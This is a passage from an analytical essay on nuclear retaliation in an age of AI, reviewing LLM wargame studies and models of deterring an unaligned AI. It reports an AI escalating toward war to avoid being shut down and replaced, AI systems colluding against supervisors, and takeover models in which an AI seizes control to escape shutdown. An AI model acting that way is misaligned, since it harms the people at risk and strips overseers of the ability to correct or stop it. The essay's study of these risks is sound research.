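The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

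A person therefore still made the final decision. Perimeter allowed retaliation even if leaders were dead or cut off, but an officer who saw no point in retaliating could still refuse to launch. The Soviet government also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so Perimeter could do little to convince Americans that retaliation was certain.

With Perimeter, losing contact after a nuclear explosion brought a launch closer. The American air force used the opposite rule for bombers it kept in the air. In a crisis they flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it also meant an enemy could stop them from retaliating by cutting their communications.

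Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

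In the first experiment, 800 members of the public estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, and their average estimate was about 12 percentage points higher for the automatic system. More of them also strongly opposed crossing Putin's line (20% compared with 11%). A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automatic threat more believable, but their willingness to cross the line no longer differed significantly.

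The 117 members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 39% in both versions, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about retaliation. Putin's threat protected a conquest, and such threats are hard to believe. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already more believable, so automation might add less to it. Schwartz and Horowitz also told people that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find it much harder to prove to an enemy that its system was on.

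### False alarms and tampering

The main danger of automatic retaliation is that it can start a war by mistake. Slantchev argues that a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Suppose there were a real attack once in 10,000 years on average and a false alarm once in 1,000. A fully automatic system would then start ten wars by mistake for every real attack it answered.

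Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Perimeter did, is much safer than launching on warning, but a state that waits can retaliate only if its forces survive the first strike.

AI might reduce errors by combining more data, but developers have almost no real examples of nuclear attacks to train it on. Biased data can also increase errors. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the officials gave it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

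A human check helps only if the person is willing to question the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that people often trust computers too much, so a future officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might accept the alarm. But an officer who can cancel retaliation gives the enemy some reason to hope it won't happen. Removing the officer makes the threat more believable, but it also takes away the group's last protection against a false alarm.

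An enemy could also tamper with the system to disable retaliation before attacking, or a third party could fake an attack to make two rivals destroy each other. Disconnecting the system from the internet wouldn't fully protect it, since the United States and Israel sabotaged an isolated Iranian nuclear plant with the Stuxnet computer worm.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams knew of a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. A machine that no human can override would be an even more valuable target, because nothing else would retaliate if it were disabled.

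### Commitments that others can inspect

A threat carried out by software has an advantage over a human promise because others might be able to read the software. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how much this can change a game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

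In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who switched to a different program would make the opponent's program defect, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

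A group could apply the same approach to weapons by handing control of them to a program that retaliates if an enemy attacks and otherwise holds fire. An enemy that could read the program, and knew that nobody could change it, would no longer have to guess whether the victim would think retaliation worthwhile.

Cooperating only with exact copies would be a bad rule for real weapons, because a single harmless difference in the code would count as hostility. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early programs brittle for this reason. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A theorem in logic shows that two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

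A program can instead simulate its opponent. Two programs that simulated each other could go on forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. This can work even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret, but for nuclear weapons a simulation would need both the enemy's software and a realistic model of the crisis.

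Duclaux and colleagues also studied players who can see only part of each other's programs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They worry that AI systems that can read one another might collude against the people supervising them. Transparency is good for deterrence, but rivals are likely to see very little of each other's weapons software. The code could reveal targets and weaknesses, so publishing it to make a threat believable could also show an enemy how to prevent the retaliation.

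The enemy would also need proof that the published program is the one connected to the missiles, and that no officer can unplug it. Reading the code wouldn't prove either. Inspectors might confirm both if they could examine the hardware and stay with it, but a government would have to trust them near its most secret weapons. Commitments that others can inspect therefore seem more plausible for AI systems that trade or negotiate through shared computers than for hidden nuclear forces.

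### Rushing to commit first

Better ways to commit can also make conflict more likely. In Slantchev's crisis game, the side that commits first gains 1 and the other loses 1, so each wants to go first. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. A side may commit before thinking through the consequences, because the other may commit while it is still thinking.

Suppose both sides in Slantchev's game can commit by destroying their means of backing down, and each must decide without knowing the other's choice. If both commit, both lose 5. In the equilibrium where the two sides behave alike, each commits about 23% of the time. The chance of disaster rises from 4% to almost 8%, and each side's average result falls from −0.2 to about −0.38. Both would be better off if neither could commit, but neither wants to give up the option while the other still has it.

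Two groups can each promise to destroy the other if attacked, and both promises can hold forever without anyone dying. But threats can conflict when they include demands. If each group commits to attack unless it gets 60% of the unclaimed resources, no division can satisfy both. The technology that makes retaliation certain can make it equally certain that extortion threats will be carried out, so it may do less to protect existing shares than to reward whoever commits first.

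AI could speed up such races by helping groups write and verify commitments much faster than diplomats could. Reading an opponent's program doesn't necessarily help, since *Policy-Conditioned Policies* reports earlier findings that being able to simulate others can enable new threats and leave players worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that most research on these games studies equilibria, in which each player's program is already a best response to the others. Players who choose their programs separately may have wrong beliefs about each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

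One proposed remedy is for the players to limit their commitments in ways guaranteed to leave nobody worse off. For example, two groups might agree that if their demands clash, their machines will destroy some empty factories instead of cities. Each group would still have to believe that the other's machine would destroy only the factories.

### A machine that refuses to kill

Delegating retaliation to AI makes a threat more believable only if the AI will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer won't take the enormous harm of using nuclear weapons into account unless someone programs it to. But many developers want advanced AI to have values that would stop it from helping to kill large numbers of people. An AI with such values might refuse to retaliate when its owner is counting on it.

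President Jimmy Carter had a similar problem because, according to Amadae, his moral scruples were so well known that nobody could believe he would preside over massive nuclear retaliation. Carter had hoped to reduce nuclear arsenals, but in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the United States to fight a long nuclear war. Such plans emphasized military and political targets, which gave retaliation a purpose beyond killing civilians. But many of those targets were in or near cities, and Amadae cites documents showing that civilians remained targets.

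Doubt about whether an AI will retaliate can greatly weaken a threat. Suppose a group's weapons are 90% likely to survive an attack, but the enemy thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI controlling them will refuse to fire. The probability of retaliation then falls from 90% to 45%, and the largest prize the threat can outweigh in the original two-group model falls from 990 to 90. If the enemy can inspect the AI and confirm that it will refuse, the threat won't deter an attack.

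A group could keep a separate launch system without humane values, but it would be more dangerous if it malfunctioned or someone stole it. The group could also plan retaliation that a humane AI might accept, such as destroying the attacker's computers and factories while sparing people. In a contest over future influence, this could restore the balance of shares almost as well as attacking cities. It would be a weaker threat against leaders who care more about their population than their factories.

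### What the pledges of human control cover

Governments have started to promise that they won't hand nuclear decisions to AI. On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had previously resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

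The statement is not binding, and it covers only the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, is more worried about AI that influences the decision earlier, by interpreting satellite images or summarizing intelligence. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were told. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but he expected its use in connected systems to be almost unavoidable.

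President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in a television interview on November 20 (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, so it could also cover a large drone attack or an engineered plague. But it leaves open what counts as major and how much a human has to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

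Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association complained in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of keeping a human involved has no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to account. Kimball wants the main nuclear states to make a formal commitment, report regularly on their use of AI and allow independent audits. Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, Britain and France as having made commitments on nuclear automation, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

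Perimeter might satisfy the wording of both US-China statements, because an officer in a bunker made the final decision. A government could also argue that a fully automatic system was under human control because a person had chosen to switch it on. To prevent automatic retaliation, the pledges need to require that a person decide after the attack, with enough time and information to refuse.

Such a rule would still let the victim choose not to retaliate, so an attacker would keep some hope of escaping retaliation. The large nuclear powers can probably accept this, since few governments would risk their cities on the chance that a rival would not respond to a nuclear attack. The rule would be harder to accept for a group whose enemy sees an enormous prize in unclaimed resources and will refrain from attacking only if retaliation is almost certain.

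## How do AI systems behave when they decide whether to retaliate?

A group that puts an AI system in charge of retaliation needs to know whether the system would retaliate, and the group's enemy will want to know too. The available evidence comes from simulated crises in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act as national leaders or advise them.

The first wargames of this kind gave reason for concern. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. In the same year, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared language models with national security experts in a wargame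 about a US-China crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that those models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was described. Later experiments ran crises for many turns, repeated the same question several times and varied details such as the country or the language.

### Payne's crisis game

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the enemy was about to strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

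Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then acted at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced. The escalation ladder had 30 steps, from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not their numerical values. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only the model that had the accident knew it was accidental.

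| Highest levels reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. However, excluding final turns, only 28 of roughly 650 moves (about 4%) were at the tactical level or above. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing.

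### Did nuclear threats make opponents back down?

Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those at the tactical threshold or above. An appendix gives the second figure as 4 of 28 cases, or 14%; a fifth case would make it 18%. Opponents also de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", or 27%, which is close to the rate for all nuclear-level actions.

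According to Payne, the few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. The detailed figures support this only weakly. Claude's actions matched its warnings more closely than GPT-5.2's did, yet opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. After nuclear use, GPT-5.2 succeeded in two of seven cases and Claude in one of twelve. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's strikes worked better because opponents did not expect them.

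The rules also favored action over threats. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. These values were hidden from the models, but a player that learned from experience would discover from the visible changes in territory that bare threats achieved little and that backing down meant losing territory.

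The low success rate is also better evidence about coercion than about deterrence, because every game began with a crisis already under way and a threat succeeded only if it made an opponent back down. Nuclear-armed states rarely achieved this in Sechser and Fuhrmann's historical data either.

How the models responded when an opponent escalated to nuclear use is more relevant to retaliation. They declined to de-escalate in 24 of the 28 cases. If all 24 counted as retaliation, *q* would be about 86%, enough in the two-group model to outweigh a prize of 660 units. But in some of these cases the AI may only have held its position, and in all of them it still had forces and territory to fight for.

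### Known restraint that invited attack

GPT-5.2 behaved cautiously in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them and lost all four it played against other models, although it had the stronger nuclear force. Opponents rated it highly credible, but they had learned to expect restraint from it.

For example, in turn 13 of one game in the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond "with appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons, but it only went as far as nuclear signaling. In the same turn, Claude reasoned that GPT-5.2 consistently backed down "when faced with nuclear reality." It made a tactical nuclear strike and went on to win. In the two-group model's terms, GPT-5.2's weapons were intact, but its record had convinced Claude that *q* was low.

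In games with a deadline, the same reputation misled opponents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of these games and won 75% of them, including all three against Claude. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's willingness to escalate could not deter Gemini because Gemini had not predicted it.

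Credibility did not guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other as credible, but their game ended in a knockout after seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Each pairing played only one game, so these results only illustrate the point, but they fit the idea that the effect of credibility depends on what players expect each other to do.

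Threats could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. In the scenario about a feared first strike, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. Gemini took the warnings as cover for a coming attack and launched full nuclear war in turn 4. In the same scenario against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence about the enemy was uncertain, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

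### When nobody can retaliate

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the threat of retaliation by having nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Each model read the same nine rounds of rising tension and then chose the final move on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it stated that the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win. Touchent presented the exercise as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

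In one version, the model's country was already far ahead and would win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40%, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But when its country was losing badly, Opus launched in 90% of runs. Touchent did not run a version in which the enemy could retaliate, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a threat would have stopped these models. The results suggest that a group that has lost its ability to retaliate should not count on moral restraint from an AI-run rival.

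Changing the language had a large effect on some models. With a Japanese prompt, Sonnet stopped launching in the version where its country was ahead. In a separate test with an English prompt, Sonnet launched 40% of the time. Telling it to write its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to write the analysis in Japanese instead gave a rate of 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral harm and lost lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. The models that launched almost every time in English also did so in the other languages.

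### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such choices are in a much larger experiment. The researchers gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, written by two experts in international relations. About half concerned escalation in a crisis. The others asked whether to join arms-control agreements, seek nuclear weapons or stop another state from getting them. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

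In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of responses choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose one.

The models often changed their answers when asked again. Answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42%. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

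The rate of nuclear options also varied with the country the model advised. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some do threaten early use. For example, a quarter of the responses they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

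The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would be steadier or more restrained than the models. Its fixed options also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of escalation responses, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched almost every time in Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline, and chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of the benchmark's escalation responses. These rates measure different things, but they make it hard to say that GPT-5.2 has a single level of willingness to use nuclear weapons.

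### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried to find out what causes such differences. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit goal to settle the dispute on its own terms.

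League and Dawson conclude that a game's objectives may matter more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the free-form moves or the missing goals explain the contrast with Payne's results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulations that also had milder results. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than decisive victories.

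Training probably has some influence too. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about ending wars or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and usually keep their doubts private. A model that learns from these texts may therefore overestimate how readily leaders would launch. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, explains GPT-5.2's caution. Both explanations are hard to test without access to the companies' training data.

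Wargames also put no real people at risk. Human players still know what a destroyed city would mean for them, but Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted by Common Dreams, suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as humans do. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames with language models should be used only to expose the failures of AI advisers, and should not inform military plans or policy without an auditable case that doing so is safe.

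### Tests on newer models

Newer models have already replaced most of those in these experiments. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented the benchmark on December 3, and it covers GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than the latest versions.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes informal tests that included the newer Claude 5.5 models. In one, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy was Chinese or Iranian, but in none when it was American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If Sonnet controlled retaliation, whether its threat was believable might depend on which country it was threatening.

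Fitoussi then varied the number of enemy deaths. Claude and GPT always refused once the strike would kill at least three enemy civilians for each citizen saved. Grok still struck 41% of the time when the ratio was 30 to 1. A retaliatory attack on cities after a war is lost might save nobody, so Claude and GPT would probably refuse it. But the strike in Fitoussi's test prevented an attack rather than retaliating for one, and a model might treat revenge or a prior promise differently.

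In another test, all five models responded to a minor naval incident by de-escalating every time. When Fitoussi added that de-escalating would get the AI shut down and replaced by equally competent diplomats, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, despite a 10% risk of war. It kept escalating when the risk rose to 60%. A threat against the country therefore might not deter Grok when its own survival is at stake.

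Fitoussi's last test was a game in which launching first scored higher than any peaceful result, and launching was also the better choice if the other side launched. Mistral's model destroyed its opponent even when the opponent had made no threat. This was rational under the game's rules, since holding back left a player open to an attack it could not respond to.

### What could an enemy conclude?

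An enemy with a copy of the AI that controls retaliation could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and count how often it launched. The threat would still have some value if the AI's decisions varied between runs. In the two-group model, the threat from an AI that retaliates in three runs out of five would outweigh a prize of 165 units.

It would be harder to know whether the tests matched the real system. Its owner might give it different instructions, goals or intelligence, any of which could change the result. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 37% when Touchent changed the language of its analysis. If the probability of retaliation did the same, the largest prize the threat could outweigh would fall from about 1,460 units to 65. An enemy that tested the wrong version could attack believing it was safe, as Gemini did when it misjudged GPT-5.2.

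Neither game tested whether a model would retaliate after its country was already destroyed, when launching could save nothing. Retaliatory threats are hard to believe because of this decision. A player in Payne's game could still gain territory after a nuclear strike, and launching guaranteed victory in Touchent's. Researchers could test the decision by describing such an attack to an AI and varying whether it had promised beforehand to retaliate. They would also need to vary the goals and wording, and compare the models with human officers given the same orders.

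## Which adversaries would retaliation fail to deter?

Deterrence works only if the adversary notices the threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior. Generous and colleagues doubt that a powerful AI outside human control would do this. They argue that legal penalties and even military force might lose their effect once such an AI could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. Deterrence could fail because the AI is irrational and misjudges the threat or fails to act on it. But a perfectly rational AI might also understand the threat and attack anyway because of its values or situation.

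Threats of retaliation cannot deter an AI system that has no lasting preferences about its own future, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed systems have none. Developers could try to create such preferences so that threats would work, but a system that badly wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

Clearer warnings might help deter an adversary that misjudges the threat of retaliation, but not one that understands it and still prefers to attack. Christiano lists ways that strategy-stealing could fail, and three of them mainly involve the second kind of adversary.

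### Humans are easier to kill

Humans need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, and an AI may not. Christiano worried that this gives an unaligned AI ways of fighting that humans can't copy. For example, an engineered plague could kill most people without damaging any computers, and releasing one in return would not harm the AI.

Goldstein (2025) describes a similar problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Human enemies can often limit a war because each has civilians and cities that the other could attack. An AI may have neither, leaving humans nothing equivalent to threaten. Some of its data centers may be inside human cities, where a retaliatory strike would kill the people it was meant to protect.

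The main reply is that AIs depend on infrastructure that people run. Chips wear out and power stations need repairs, so an AI that killed everyone might soon stop working. This dependence deters an attack much as retaliation does, but without anyone having to survive the attack or decide to respond. Suppose that in the two-group model, A attacks B and then loses 80% of its own units because B's workers no longer maintain them. A is left with 10 units to B's 5, so its share rises only to 67%. A attacks only if the prize is above 240 units, even though B never retaliates. If A loses 90% of its units, its share does not rise at all, so no prize is large enough to make it attack.

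People disagree about how long this protection will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of it being possible within 20 years is less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

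Lee thinks robots are far from matching the human hand or the body's durability, while Cotra thinks their main weakness is intelligence. Lee also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to regain the practical know-how to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable.

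An AI might be able to attack while it still needs some human workers. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, following instructions through earpieces, could do the jobs that robots can't. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, spread across mines, forests and telephone lines around the world. If Cotra is closer to the truth, an AI could spare a small workforce and attack everyone else.

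As AI comes to depend less on people, people have to rely more on the damage they can threaten. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures people's leverage by adding what an AI would lose without their cooperation to what they could destroy. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them better off than before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 5%, the AI would lose 3% of its output without their cooperation, and they could destroy another 4%. Their leverage is then 7%. If the AI's output grows tenfold and people can still destroy only the same amount, the threat shrinks to 0.4% and their leverage to 3.4%, below the 5% they need.

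Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt. The share people need could also fall, because AI makes land and energy more productive. But the example shows why a retaliatory force that is adequate today may become too small even if the enemy never learns to destroy it.

### Demanding half the world

Christiano's second case is a group with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other groups can't copy this strategy because they own almost everything that would be destroyed. Threatening to retaliate adds little deterrence, since the small group would already lose everything by carrying out its own threat.

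If the majority refuses and the group is bluffing, the majority keeps its 99%. If it gives in, it keeps 50%. So giving in is better once the majority thinks there is more than a 49.5% chance that the group will carry out the threat. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If the group asks only to go from 1% to 2%, giving in is better once that chance is just over 1%. But the group can then ask again, and others may try the same thing.

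The best defense may be a reputation for refusing every such demand. A group that cares at all about its 1% gains nothing by making a threat that it expects to fail and would then have to carry out. But the group may doubt that the majority will refuse, or may have committed itself to the threat before finding out whether the majority would. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats might be hard to prevent, and that the future could lose much of its value if some are carried out.

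Nuclear threats have a poor record of winning concessions, but this is only partly reassuring, because the states that made them had a lot to lose. Threats from a group that held 1% of the world and cared little about keeping it would be more credible.

### Little to lose

Christiano's third case is recklessness. An actor that cares little whether the world survives will take risks that others won't, and it can win because the others back down. In the button game, B took everything because ruin was no worse for B than losing.

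Retaliation can also fail to deter an actor because of its circumstances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants to preserve itself and learns that a new version will replace it. Such an AI might act against humans even if it were unsure of success, because it would be replaced anyway if it waited.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov models how such an AI's choice depends on its patience. The AI earns one unit of reward per time step until humans shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is the same at every step. It can instead take a one-time loss of reward to seize control and end that risk. A discount factor measures its patience. At 0.99, reward at each step counts for 99% as much as reward one step earlier.

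Damage that an AI can recover from may be enough to deter a short-sighted AI but not a patient one. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values cooperation at about 50 units and control at 99, so it would accept a loss of almost 49 units to take over. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would accept a loss of about 908 units. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not take over even if retaliation caused no loss.

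Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that humans may retaliate by destroying the AI, and that a takeover costs nothing otherwise. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, the probability of retaliation needed to deter it depends heavily on how safe it is without fighting:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Retaliation probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 49% |
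| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

An AI with a secure future is much easier to deter because it has more to lose. People who make shutdown more likely therefore weaken their own threat of retaliation. But they can't promise never to shut an AI down, because they may need to stop one whose aims turn out to be dangerous.

### Losing 99% and still winning

AI systems can run in many places, and surviving copies or backups can replace any that an enemy destroys. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could therefore accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild and then take the unclaimed resources without opposition.

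Retaliation deters a share-maximizer even less here than in the original two-group model, where mutual ruin returned each side to a 50% share. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, and A knows that if it destroys all of B's units, B's forces will retaliate and destroy 99% of A's. A would be left with half a unit, but that would be 100% of the total. Even if A also values its surviving units, it still attacks whenever the prize is worth more than 99 units.

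How much A loses by rebuilding depends on its patience. If half a unit doubles every year, A needs almost seven years to get back to 50. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would lose about half the value of the prize by waiting that long, while one that discounts it by 0.1% a year would lose less than 1%.

Bystanders are a strong objection to this argument, because A can accept losing 99% of its units only if no other group is left to take advantage. If a third group with 50 units stays out of the war, A's share falls from a third before the attack to 1%, since A has only half a unit left.

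Retaliation can also target what the AI needs to rebuild. A backup can't run without chips and electricity, and Cotra notes that one company, TSMC, is still the bottleneck in making AI chips. Destroying a few chip factories might delay an AI far longer than destroying most of its data centers. This would work less well if the AI had spread out its factories or stored enough chips to start again.

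Goldstein suggests making such threats explicit. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks, and Goldstein imagines a list that matches each human city with a particular cluster of AI computers. The AI would know which computers it would lose for each attack, and a limited attack need not lead to total war. But the list would deter an AI only if it valued those computers more than what it could gain by attacking.

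The essay's author replied that an actor may attack with a small lead if it cares mainly about the distant future, recovers easily or tolerates risk. A government that values its existing people and cities must be almost certain of winning with very small losses before attacking.

In the two-group model, with a prize of 1,000 units, the threat deters A only if A thinks retaliation is about 90% likely. If A cares a hundred times as much about the units it already has, 8% is enough. If it cares a tenth as much, the threshold is 99%. The same retaliatory force could therefore easily deter one rival but not another.

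### Leaders who no longer need civilians

Human governments could move toward the dangerous end of this range. The essay warns that once machines do most of the work, leaders may have less practical reason to protect their civilians. If leaders are safe from attack, they may be more willing to risk other people's lives for a strategic gain. The author thinks authoritarian governments would have fewer qualms about this than democracies, and worries more about leaders seizing resources or bargaining by raising the risk of war than about a deliberate attempt to win a nuclear war.

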